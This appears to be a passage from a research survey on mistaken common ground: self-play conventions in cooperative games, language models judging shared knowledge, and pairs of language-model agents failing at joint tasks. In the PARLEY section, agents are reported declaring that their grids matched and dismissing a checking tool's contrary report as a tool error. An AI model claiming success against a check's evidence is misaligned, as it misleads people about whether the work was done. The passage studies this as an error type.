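The researchers trained ten pairs of agents by self-play and then matched agents from different pairs. About half the new pairings scored +10 and the rest −10. More self-play wouldn't have exposed these failures, because every agent already had a perfect score with its original partner.

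If Bob reads the signal correctly with probability *q*, using the bulb is worth

10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10

on average. Removing the barrier always brings 5 points, so the bulb is the better choice only if *q* is above 0.75. Between strangers *q* is about 0.5, and the bulb is worth nothing on average. The self-play agents use it anyway, as if *q* were 1.

### Cooking with strangers

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested how well agents trained together work with people. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. Some agents had trained by self-play, some in a small population of AI agents, and some with a model that imitated human players.

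Sixty people recruited online each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agents trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about matched the best of the others in the remaining two. Overall, they did significantly better than both other types. This analysis left out games in which people were uncooperative, for example by deliberately getting in the agent's way. With all the games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (*p* = 0.06).

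In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, and waited for the human to deliver soup from it while the human was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

These look like clashes between conventions, but Carroll and colleagues also considered whether training with the human model had simply exposed agents to a wider variety of situations. They thought this explanation unlikely, but Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found that a lack of such exposure explained much of the gap between self-play and cross-play. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and another ten by self-play that started from situations collected from mixed pairings. No agent trained with a different one, so the agents could not develop shared conventions.

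| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | Varied situations: self-play | Varied situations: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the other two kitchens, there was hardly any gap to begin with.

Gessler and colleagues also devised a version of the cat-and-dog game in which the players don't need a convention. Alice presses any one of several buttons, and the game lights an odd- or even-numbered bulb depending on the animal. Bob can always guess the animal correctly by checking whether the bulb's number is odd or even. However, a Bob trained by self-play learns only about the bulbs that his own Alice tends to light, and he fails when a new Alice presses a different button.

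Two agents with compatible conventions can still get a low cross-play score if they fail to recognise an unfamiliar situation. The original Overcooked results are therefore weaker evidence about common ground than they first appeared.

### Hints that mean different things

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, provides better evidence. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own. Together they try to play the cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use a hint to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Hints are scarce, so experienced players give them additional meanings.

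In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues tested agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder, then the leading learning method for the card game Hanabi. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. One agent hinted at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card.

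The researchers' remedy, Other-Play, stops agents from relying on arbitrary labels. In their example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents each learn to use one of the nine, so two strangers match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would score 0.9 every time if both chose the tenth lever, the only one that stands out. Other-Play leads agents to it by shuffling the labels of equivalent choices differently for each player during training, so that an agent can't count on its partner to favour the same one of the nine.

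In Hanabi, Other-Play shuffles the card colours during training. This raised the average cross-play score, which measures how well separately trained agents play together, from 2.52 to 15.32. Training agents to predict which of their cards were playable, without shuffling the colours, raised the score from 2.52 to 17.65. Combining the two methods raised it to 22.07.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. Its score with these similar agents was evidently a poor predictor of its score with people.

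Other-Play doesn't remove every arbitrary convention. Even when the colours are shuffled, an agent can still use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that Other-Play can also have several equally good but incompatible solutions. The agents would then also have to agree on how to choose between them.

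### Learning without unstated conventions

Off-belief learning goes further by changing how an agent interprets its partner's actions. Suppose a partner points out a green card. The agent learns from this hint that the card is green. If both players name a colour only when the card is playable, the hint also means "play this", but a stranger may not follow that convention.

At the first level of off-belief learning, an agent treats all past actions as if a player had chosen them at random. A random player would be just as likely to point out a green card whether or not it was playable, so the agent learns from the hint only that the card is green. The agent still assumes that everyone will play sensibly from now on, so it has a reason to give useful hints.

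During training, the program repeatedly draws a hypothetical state of the game that fits what the agent would know if earlier moves had been random. It works out how well each action would do from that state, and the agent learns from the results. With this training, Bob learns nothing from the bulb in the cat-and-dog game, so Alice removes the barrier, and each agent scores 5 with any partner trained the same way.

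At the second level, the agent interprets past actions as if a first-level agent had taken them, and so on. Conventions return, but each level builds on the one below instead of on accidents of training. Hu and colleagues compared the results in Hanabi, where they also paired agents with a program that imitated human players:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
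| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The agents in the first row used different neural networks, so the comparison with them is only rough. Playing without conventions lowered self-play scores by about 3 points, and off-belief agents at level 4 regained nearly all of them. The Other-Play agents had also settled on using number hints to tell a partner what to play. They scored 4.05 with an agent that used colour hints, compared with 21.78 for off-belief agents at level 4.

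Hu and colleagues prove that, in games where players take turns, agents using the same starting assumption and settings should arrive at the same strategy. The proof doesn't cover simultaneous choices, so two drivers choosing a side of the road at the same moment could still settle on the left in one training run and the right in another.

Off-belief agents still depend on common ground about the training method and the rules of the game. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that earlier work assumed common knowledge of the task. Agents trained on that assumption may coordinate badly if each has a slightly different understanding of the task, so the researchers trained agents on imperfect versions of the task.

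### How well agents now work with strangers

Agents trained separately by the same method can now work together almost as well as copies of one agent, at least in some tasks. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, achieved close to perfect cross-play in Hanabi with a standard learning algorithm. They gave the agents a larger than usual reward for keeping their choices random during training, which discourages them from committing to one of several equivalent conventions. But in another game, Yokai, a reward large enough to make all the agents converge on compatible strategies also made them play extremely badly.

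*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that simulated drivers' results in cross-play closely matched those in self-play. Perhaps the roads allowed them few arbitrary conventions.

Most of these tests change only the random starting point of training, whereas separate companies would also write different code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) therefore compared 11 versions of Other-Play in Yokai. With unfamiliar partners, agents averaged 4.89 when the partner came from the same version and 4.85 when it came from another. The small difference is encouraging, but one team made all the versions and tested them in only one game.

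*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) describes playing Hanabi with unfamiliar partners, especially humans, as an unsolved problem, even though the best self-play methods average 24.61 out of 25 points.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, looked for the conventions directly. They calculated how often a card should fail given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, then subtracted how often it actually failed. This *convention gap* was 1.6 percentage points for first-level off-belief agents, 21.7 for fifth-level agents and 26.2 for humans from an online community that teaches its conventions. The gap isn't a pure measure of convention, because a partner who simply tends to point out playable cards also creates one.

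The humans and agents differed most over hints that pointed to a card other than the ones they touched. When humans played a card straight after a colour hint about another card, the gap was 61.3 points, compared with 13.7 for the fifth-level agents. One of these agents could easily miss the meaning of such a hint from a human. The fifth-level agents scored 24.16, against 18.52 for the average human game, so general skill doesn't explain the difference.

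Some tasks also require partners to work out a convention after they meet. Gessler and colleagues built kitchens that require this, and all the methods they tested performed poorly. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) tries to address this by letting agents see what their partner is attending to, so that they can settle on the same choice during play. It reports better results than competing methods in three games.

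### Is this mistaken common ground?

When Alice signals "cat" to a new partner, she acts as if they shared a convention, but she may not believe that they do. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines conventions as sets of policies, and counts two policies as compatible if they score well together. This definition also applies to agents that have no beliefs about each other.

A self-play agent is often just a fixed rule for turning observations into actions. The rule worked in training because the partner followed the same convention, but the agent may have no separate model of a partner. Carroll and colleagues write that self-play agents "expect the other player to be like themselves". Their evidence is that the agents' own policies predicted human actions poorly. This shows that the policies suit a partner who behaves differently from humans, but not that the agents make any predictions about their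 partner. Off-belief learning uses explicit beliefs about hidden cards, but only to train the policy that later plays the game.

A self-play agent with a frozen policy is better described as acting on an unshared convention than as having mistaken common ground. It has no evidence about its new partner, whereas the locked card players locked because of how their current partner had played. The term "mistaken common ground" is better kept for agents that have formed some estimate of their partner, however crude.

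The distinction affects what could put the problem right. Suppose that Bob plays the cat-and-dog game ten times with an Alice who uses the opposite signals, and that he finds out after each guess whether he was right:

- If he has never modelled a partner, he guesses wrongly every time and the pair loses 100 points.
- If he is still modelling her, he guesses wrongly once and then reverses his reading of the bulb. The pair gains 9 × 10 − 10 = 80 points.
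- If he modelled an earlier Alice and has since stopped, the pair also loses 100 points, but a prompt to start modelling again could save most of them.

An experimenter couldn't tell from the scores alone whether Bob had never modelled Alice or had stopped modelling her. They would need to check whether he had ever adapted to a partner, or could do so again. Even if Bob is still learning, he can adapt to Alice only if she isn't changing her signals at the same time.

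Cross-play also provides little evidence about the slow and rapid declines in the simulation, because two fixed agents with clashing conventions do badly from the first game.

Research on *ad hoc teamwork*, which studies agents that join unfamiliar partners without prior coordination, comes closer to the original failure. These agents usually try to learn about their partners as they work. *The Collaboration Gap* describes some agents that choose between several known types of partner and some that update their beliefs about a partner after each action. An agent that settled on the wrong type and stopped updating would be a case of mistaken common ground in the full sense.

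Language models can also put their expectations about a partner into words. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 had to choose the same lever as an unknown partner. It reasoned that another language model would probably arrive at the same rule independently. This assumption about what the two have in common can be wrong.

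## Do language models overestimate what a partner shares with them?

DeepSeek V3.2 assumed that an unknown language model would reason as it did, and it may have been right. Such an assumption is an overestimate only if the partner doesn't share the information or reasoning. Researchers can check by setting a task in which they know what each party has seen and comparing that with what a model assumes the parties share.

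### Judging whether two people mean the same thing

The HCRC Map Task is a collection of 128 recorded conversations. In each one, a giver describes a route marked on their map so that a follower can draw it on a second map. Neither can see the other's map, and the maps differ on purpose. Some landmarks appear on only one map, some have different names, and some appear twice on the giver's map but only once on the follower's.

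In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) took 13,077 expressions, such as "the parked van", and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to infer what each person thought they referred to. In one conversation, the giver's map has two places called "vast meadow", and the follower's has only the upper one. The giver means the lower one. The follower asks about the meadow, the giver confirms the name, and both believe they are talking about the same place. When the follower describes where it is, the giver accepts the description and switches to the upper meadow. Later the giver mentions the lower one again, and the follower can't find it.

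Both people had the same landmark in mind for 72.1 percent of the expressions. Another 26.0 percent were still pending, for example because the listener hadn't yet found the landmark. In the remaining 1.8 percent (239 cases), both believed they had understood each other but had different landmarks in mind, a two-sided mistake about common ground. Landmarks that appeared twice on the giver's map caused 115 of these mistakes.

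In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) then tested whether vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, could tell these cases apart. They used five fairly small open models from the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families, with 2 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model read part of a conversation with one expression marked, then answered a yes-or-no question about whether the two people took it to mean the same landmark. In the prompt, the researchers warned that the maps might differ and that people can misunderstand each other even when a conversation sounds smooth.

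The researchers varied what the model knew about the maps. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, the model they studied most closely:

| Information about the maps | Answered yes | Correct when the two agreed | Correct when pending | Correct when they misunderstood each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 59.0% | 69.1% | 47.3% |
| Both maps | 72.7% | 82.2% | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| Giver's map only | 79.1% | 87.9% | 44.1% | 37.2% |
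| Follower's map only | 79.4% | 87.2% | 41.9% | 25.5% |
| Written list of landmarks and differences | 71.6% | 81.0% | 54.0% | 36.8% |
| Blank images | 18.4% | 22.0% | 91.3% | 86.6% |

With the maps, the model became better at recognising when two people had agreed and worse at recognising when they had not yet agreed. Li and colleagues conclude that it confuses what the two could share with what they have established through conversation. If a landmark is on the maps, the model tends to assume that both people have settled on it. A written list had nearly the same effect as the maps, so the effect seems to come from the information rather than the images. Blank images and maps from an unrelated pair both made the model answer no most of the time.

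### Is this really overestimation?

The correct answer was yes in 72.1 percent of cases, and with both maps the model answered yes about that often. Its errors were nearly balanced: it wrongly answered yes about 1,750 times and no about 1,680 times. Without maps, it wrongly answered yes about 1,180 times and no about 3,870 times, so it underestimated common ground by a wide margin. It overestimated common ground only when it had a single map.

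The results for the other four models give even less support for a general tendency to overestimate. With both maps, the share of yes answers rose from 48 to 71 percent for Qwen3-VL-2B, from 28 to 40 percent for Gemma-3-4B, and from 11 to 23 percent for Gemma-3-12B, but fell from 37 to 23 percent for Qwen3-VL-4B. So three of the five models answered yes far too rarely even with both maps. The Gemma models also had more trouble reading the hand-drawn maps, which may be why the maps affected them less.

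Li and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen3-VL-8B's overall share of yes answers doesn't show a bias on its own, and they put more weight on its confidence. When it had both maps, the model gave its answers an average probability of 91 percent, but it was right in only 52 percent of the cases where the two people had not reached agreement. Reading more of the conversation also improved its score about half as much when it had both maps as when it had none. They take this to mean that the model relied on the maps instead of following the conversation, though a model that already has the maps may have less to gain from reading more.

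The results with a single map matter most for joint work, because an agent usually sees only its own information. Given only the follower's map, the model missed about three quarters of the misunderstandings. That map shows only one parked van, so nothing on it suggests that the giver might mean another. Unlike a real follower, the model could only read other people's conversation and couldn't ask which van the giver meant.

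The model also wasn't very good at the task. With both maps, it was right 73.7 percent of the time, while a program that always answered yes would have been right 72.1 percent of the time. Such a program would miss every misunderstanding, but misunderstandings are so rare in these conversations that this hardly affects the score.

The correct answers are also in some doubt because GPT-5 supplied them. One of the researchers checked 504 expressions from three conversations and found at least one error in 5.6 percent of them. If that rate held throughout, about 730 expressions would contain an error, three times the number labelled as misunderstandings. GPT-5 may also have overestimated common ground. In one conversation, the giver mistook the end of the route for the start, and the two people misunderstood each other for nearly half the conversation, but GPT-5 didn't detect this from the beginning.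 Li and colleagues think this was partly because GPT-5 had information from both maps and so treated contradictions as noise.

Still, GPT-5 agreed completely with the human check on 94.4 percent of the expressions. It had more help than the smaller models, including a fixed series of questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a stronger model with suitable instructions can distinguish between two people's interpretations much better than Qwen3-VL-8B did.

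### Choosing a word together

Researchers usually test a language model's theory of mind by asking it about a story. In the Sally-Anne task, for example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The model should answer that Sally will look in the basket, because she still believes the marble is there. Language models often do well on such questions, but they may have seen many similar ones in training, and answering doesn't require them to coordinate with anyone.

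Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, instead had two copies of a model play a game. Each copy receives a profession and the same four words, and the two win only if they choose the same word without communicating. They have to find a *Schelling point*, an option that stands out enough for each to expect the other to choose it. In one scenario, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what they know about each other:

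| Condition | What the players know | Expected word |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Each knows the other's profession | stitches |
| Asymmetric | The tailor knows that the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon doesn't know the partner's profession | scalpel |
| Zero knowledge | Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle |

The prompts also tell each player what its partner knows. In the asymmetric condition, the surgeon's profession is common ground, but only the tailor knows that it is a tailor. The tailor should therefore ignore its own profession and choose "scalpel". If it chooses "fabric", it is treating its private knowledge as shared.

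Sometimes both players choose "fabric" and win. The surgeon has no good reason to choose that word, so the match is weak evidence that either player understood the other's position. It could result from luck, or from a preference for certain words that two copies of the same model are bound to share. Rocca and colleagues therefore count matches on the expected word separately from other matches. Even a match on "scalpel" is better evidence of the tailor's understanding than of the surgeon's, because a surgeon that never thought about its partner would probably choose "scalpel" too.

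The researchers tested 14 models, from open models with 1 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model played 90 games, covering ten scenarios in all three conditions with three prompts. In one prompt, the researchers asked only for an answer. In another, they asked the model to think step by step, and in the third, they asked it to consider what each player knew about the other.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every symmetric and asymmetric game. Most of the other models chose it in less than half of the symmetric games and generally in only 20 to 30 percent of the asymmetric ones. In the zero-knowledge condition, most models matched in 10 to 30 percent of games when the prompt asked them to consider each player's knowledge, and almost never without that prompt. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in one game out of 16, or about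 6 percent. The models' rates are rough because each combination of condition and prompt had only ten games. Two of the ten scenarios are also nearly the same, with a tailor and a surgeon in both.

In the asymmetric games, most failures came from the player that knew more, and the most common problem was that a model ignored or misstated what its partner knew. One model playing the tailor clearly overestimated common ground when it wrote that the surgeon knew it was a tailor, although the prompt had explicitly said otherwise, and chose "fabric". In the zero-knowledge condition, the most common problem was that a player chose the word associated with its own profession as if anyone would think of it.

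The expected answer in the zero-knowledge condition is debatable. "Bicycle" stands out because it is unrelated to the other words, but "stitches" also stands out because it goes with both "fabric" and "scalpel". A pair could reasonably fail because one player chose "bicycle" and the other chose "stitches". But most failures happened because at least one player chose its own professional word.

### Knowing what a partner knows, and using it

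Rocca and colleagues use an earlier distinction between *literal* and *functional* theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is correctly tracking what another agent believes or will do, and functional theory of mind is acting sensibly on that knowledge. They found many games in which the models correctly described what both players knew but still chose different words. Such a model might pass a false-belief test and then act as if its partner shared its private knowledge, much as Keysar's participants reached for objects even though they could have worked out that the director couldn't see them.

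Telling models to think about their partner helped only some of them. Weaker models' reasoning about their partner often contradicted the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't need the instruction in the symmetric and asymmetric conditions, but it struggled without it in the zero-knowledge condition. It could evidently reason about a partner that knew nothing about it, but didn't reliably do so unprompted.

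Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning stayed consistent with what the prompt said about each player's knowledge, and it chose accordingly. This is the most direct evidence for why it did so much better than the other models, of which only Gemma 4 31B did the same systematically. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also a reasoning model, so it may have worked through the problem before answering even when the prompt asked only for a word.

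But Gemini 3.1 Pro had an advantage over the other models because it had written the scenarios, so its own idea of which word best fits a surgeon counted as correct. This probably explains little of the gap, since the link between surgeons and scalpels is well known and the weaker models' mistakes were mostly about knowledge rather than words. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged every model's written reasoning, including its own, and Rocca and colleagues have not yet formally compared its judgements with human ones. The win rates don't depend on those judgements.

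The study can't separate the effects of size, training and extra reasoning. It does show that results from small models don't automatically apply to the strongest ones, at least when a model plays with a copy of itself. A different partner might not find the same word most obvious.

### Tracking what a group has agreed

Most joint tasks involve more than one fact, and what people share changes as they work. In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) recorded groups of four building a structure from large Lego blocks. Three "directors" each had a picture of the structure from a different side, and none could solve the puzzle alone. Only the fourth person, the builder, could touch the blocks.

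The researchers turned the speech, gestures and building moves of ten groups into written descriptions. They asked language models to list what each group believed in common after each step, such as that a green block was on top of a red one. For comparison, they used a set of rules based on the assumptions that people believe what they see and say, and that their actions show what they intend. The rules added a statement to the common ground when at least two people accepted it at the same time.

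The score measures how far two lists overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. It is twice the number of shared items divided by the total length of both lists. If a model lists four beliefs, the rules list six, and two appear on both, the score is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. Over whole conversations in the nine groups that completed the task, the models averaged:

| Model | Overlap with the rules' list of shared beliefs | Overlap with the actual structure, when asked to predict it |
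|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini, with GPT-5 where it left out answers | 0.36 | 0.25 |

The low scores in the first column don't show whether the models overestimated common ground, because a list that is too long can score as badly as one that is too short. The scores may also be due as much to the rules as to the models. The rules' own list overlapped with the finished structure by only 0.37. Qwen3 4B predicted the structure best, but its account of what the group believed matched the rules' account least.

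The rules also set a low bar for common ground. They would count Betty's visit as common ground between Fred and Barney even when she emailed them separately. Two directors who hear each other agree have better grounds for assuming common ground, so the rules may work reasonably well in a meeting. But the rules could still count two private opinions as a shared one.

The tenth group provides some evidence against overestimation. It worked for almost 54 minutes, compared with an average of about 7 for the others, and still got the structure wrong. Confusion was widespread in the group, so the rules yielded little common ground. The lists from Qwen and the GPT models were small or even empty, and they matched the rules' list perfectly. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models could recognise when a group lacked common ground, although they had trouble working out what a more successful group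 shared. One group isn't enough to tell whether the models recognised the confusion or just found little to list.

### Adjusting to an unfamiliar pace

In these studies, a model must judge what someone knows. In The Mind, a card game played without talking, a player must also learn what its partner's pauses mean. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* describes games between simple programs and 150 people or various AI systems, including GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available in October 2026.

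Some of the programs waited half a second for every number between the last card played and their own lowest card. So after five seconds of silence, the program's lowest card had to be more than 10 above the last one. A player that wrongly assumed a quarter of a second per number would conclude that it was more than 20 above. That player might then play a card 15 above the last one while the program still held one 12 above. This would be a mistake about strategic common ground, because the player would be wrong about what a pause meant to its partner.

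Players can avoid repeating such errors by learning their partner's pace. The researchers counted how often players put down a card too early, and compared the first third of a game with the last. The partners in this comparison also adjusted their own pace. The "linear" partners waited in proportion to the gap between cards, and the "Bayesian" partners also took the player's silence as evidence about the player's cards.

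| Player and partner | First third | Last third |
|---|---|---|
| People with linear partners | 18.8% | 12.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra with linear partners | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| People with Bayesian partners | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra with Bayesian partners | 10.0% | 7.2% |

The partners' error rates hardly changed, so the improvement seems to have come from the people themselves. The researchers conclude that GPT-6 Astra adapted only to a limited extent. Other results support this. People's play fitted different strategies with different partners, whereas each AI system tended to play the same way with every partner.

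However, GPT-6 Astra made fewer errors than people did at the start, and still made fewer at the end. With Bayesian partners, its error rate fell by 28 percent and people's fell by 27 percent. It clearly adapted less than people did only with linear partners. It also played ten games with each kind of partner, compared with 30 for people, so a real improvement would have been harder to detect.

Mistaken common ground would explain the results with linear partners, because an agent that believed it already knew its partner's pace would have no reason to adapt. But the experiment didn't measure what the models believed about their partners. A simpler explanation is that GPT-6 Astra may have seen too little of the game at a time to learn its partner's pace. The models that played through text prompts, apparently including GPT-6 Astra in this comparison, saw only the five most recent plays, while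 people could draw on everything they remembered from a game of 110 cards.

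## What happens to joint work when language-model agents lack common ground?

An agent can misjudge what its partner knows and still finish the job, if the mistake doesn't matter or the partner notices it in time. Tests of what language models believe about a partner therefore don't show how well the models work together. To find out, researchers have given pairs of agents mazes, puzzles, housework in simulated homes and programming assignments. Many pairs do badly, sometimes at tasks that one agent can manage alone. It is hard to tell how many of these failures come from mistaken common ground, because an agent that misreads a picture or plans a poor route can also spoil the result.

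### Half a maze each

*The Collaboration Gap* tested 32 language models on 6-by-6 mazes. Each model first worked alone with a complete map, then alone with two partial maps that each hid about half the squares but together showed everything. Two agents then each received one of the partial maps and had up to 50 turns of conversation to reach the goal, agreeing on every step. The pairs did worse, and the difficulty of combining partial maps can't explain why, because the lone agent also had to combine them.

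The score is the share of the shortest route that the agents covered. If the route has 8 steps and the agents' last valid position is 2 steps from the goal, they score (8 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.75.

With the complete map, half the models were nearly perfect. About a third did significantly worse with two half-maps. In pairs, almost every model did worse than it had alone, even when its partner was a copy of itself. OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-mini could solve the mazes alone, but two copies of it reached the goal only 1 percent of the time. The results also depended on who spoke first when gpt-4.1-mini worked with o3, a stronger model from the same company:

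| First to speak | Partner | Average score | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| o3 | gpt-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 52% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | o3 | 0.62 | 31% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | gpt-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

Some of the loss had causes other than a lack of common ground. A lone agent could write out its whole route and then review it, while a pair had to agree on every step in conversation. Some pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 agents decided to explore separately, which the grading software couldn't track, so the model's score of 0.48 when paired with a copy of itself is lower than it would otherwise have been. The prompt also told all the agents that the game was timed and that they should hurry, which gave paired agents a reason not to check what their partner meant.

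The strongest model, GPT-5, scored 0.99 when paired with a copy of itself, and its few recorded failures were grading errors. It did almost as well on grids of up to ten by ten. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the best models of late 2026 may have no gap left in mazes of this size.

### One notation, two meanings

One exchange in the maze study clearly shows mistaken common ground. Two copies of xAI's Grok 3 described their maps in coordinates. One gave the row before the column without saying so, and the other gave the column before the row. Both placed the start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5), which are the same in either order, so nothing seemed wrong.

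The agent that put rows first proposed moving right to (1, 2). Its partner, which put columns first, objected that (1, 2) was a wall, meaning the square below the start. Although its own map showed a clear path at (1, 2), the row-first agent deferred to its partner, apologised, and called it safe to move down to (2, 1), which was the wall its partner had meant.

Both agents mistakenly assumed that they shared a notation. Evidence of the mistake appeared almost immediately, when one map had a path at a square where the other had a wall. Both maps showed the same maze, so either somebody had misread a map or the two agents meant different squares. The agent instead reasoned that a wall on one map ruled the square out. Klein and colleagues described people explaining away such discrepancies in much the same way, though people usually kept their own view, while the agent gave up its own.

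### How much does grounding explain?

The 2025 preprint of *The Collaboration Gap* relied on examples like this one to explain why pairs did badly. The version presented at the COLM conference in 2026 added a statistical analysis of 53 pairings, with 50 conversations from each. The researchers used two language models to record whether each agent agreed on the start and goal, shared its map, and tried to merge the two maps. They also recorded whether the agents merged the maps at the outset, gradually or never. They used these records to calculate a grounding score between 0 and 1.

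Pairings with higher grounding scores did better in the mazes. The correlation was 0.69, so grounding accounts statistically for just under half of the variation between pairings. Grounding also seems to make planning useful. Planning more than three moves ahead brought no benefit to pairs with a grounding score of 0, but at a score of 1 it was associated with a gain of about 0.24 in the maze.

Strong models may simply be better at both grounding and mazes. The researchers controlled for each model's strength and family but acknowledge that a moderately important factor they didn't measure could weaken the link between grounding, planning and success.

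A low grounding score also doesn't necessarily mean that agents had mistaken common ground. Many of the smaller models never shared their maps. They moved one square at a time, asking for information along the way, and may never have believed they had a shared map. The two copies of Grok 3, by contrast, would get half the available points just for sharing their maps and agreeing on the start and goal. The score measures whether agents perform the steps of grounding and can't detect misunderstandings between them. The analysis therefore doesn't estimate how many failures came from mistaken common ground.

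Disagreements occurred in about half of the conversations, and the odds of one were 40 percent lower when an agent worked with its own copy. Copies of the same model still suffered large losses in the mazes, so the absence of disagreement wasn't good evidence that they understood each other. When a disagreement did arise, strong models in the second position were somewhat more likely than medium ones to dispute strategy or notation, possibly because they noticed misunderstandings that weaker models let pass.

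### Letting the stronger agent start

The researchers compared opening messages to see why it mattered which model spoke first. When o3 opened, it listed the squares on its map by row and column, explained that the numbering began at the top left, and asked about particular squares it couldn't see. gpt-4.1-mini opened by saying it could move right or down and asking what its partner saw. When o3 replied to an opening like this, it partly copied its partner's style and no longer tried to establish the whole map.

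This suggested a procedure that the researchers call *relay inference*, in which a strong model starts the conversation and a weaker one then takes its place. Two copies of gpt-4.1-mini did substantially better after a single message from o3, and the effect was the same with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only its own half-map when it wrote the message, so it couldn't have given away the full route.

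The reverse order worked less well. When two weak models started and o3 replaced one of them, o3 could help less the longer they had been talking. In the preprint, the researchers write that o3 struggled to recover after the first four turns, and they suspect it was again imitating its partner's style. However, stepping into a wall ended the game, so some games may have ended before o3 joined.

Relay inference shows that the opening matters a great deal, but not exactly why. o3's message contained an explicit notation, which would have prevented the mistake that the copies of Grok 3 made. But it also contained an accurate description of half the maze, which a weak model might never have volunteered. Either the notation or the description could explain the improvement, and only the notation is related to mistaken common ground.

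### Agreeing on something false

*PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) recorded 400 conversations between copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each pair had up to 30 turns to complete one of four tasks, and 60.5 percent succeeded. The success rate was 34 percent when one agent described abstract shapes for its partner to put in order, 55 percent when an agent with a map guided a partner that couldn't see it, 73 percent when the agents filled in a grid together, and 80 percent when they looked for differences between two versions of a scene.

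Hernandez and Wilson then had GPT-4o search the transcripts for errors. It found 1,621, which they sorted by similarity into six types. The most common, failing to verify progress, made up 34.7 percent of the errors. One of their examples comes from the grid task, in which one agent can place only crosses and the other only noughts. A checking tool reported that one square still differed from the target, but both agents declared that the grids "perfectly match" and attributed the report to a tool error.

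The two agents understood each other well, even though their mistake looks like a failure of shared understanding. Each believed that the grids matched and knew that its partner believed it too. They had common ground, but the belief they shared was false, as when Fred and Barney both take Napoleon to have been Greek. Better partner modelling wouldn't have helped, because the information they needed was in the tool and neither agent had it.

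The type that Hernandez and Wilson call *grounding* is closer to the present topic. It covers ambiguous, verbose or repetitive messages that fail to establish a shared understanding. They also counted how many conversations contained at least one error of each type. These are the four types for which they give figures:

| Type of error | Share of all errors | Successful conversations with one | Failed conversations with one |
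|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading the picture | 5.6% | 25.6% | 7.6% |
| Ignoring feedback | 21.2% | 21.5% | 78.5% |
| Failing to verify | 34.7% | 89.3% | 70.3% |
| Grounding | 17.4% | 42.1% | 62.7% |

Ignoring feedback is the error that best distinguishes failed conversations from successful ones. In one case, an agent submitted a sequence of shapes, learned that two were wrong, tried something else, and then submitted the original sequence again. Failing to verify, however, was more common in successful conversations, perhaps because agents that checked more had more chances to make mistakes.

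The table allows a rough estimate of how many failures grounding errors might explain. About 99 of the 158 failed conversations and 102 of the 242 successful ones contained a grounding error. About 49 percent of conversations with such an error failed, compared with about 30 percent of those without one. If the lower rate had applied to all 400 conversations, about 118 would have failed, a quarter fewer than the 158 that did.

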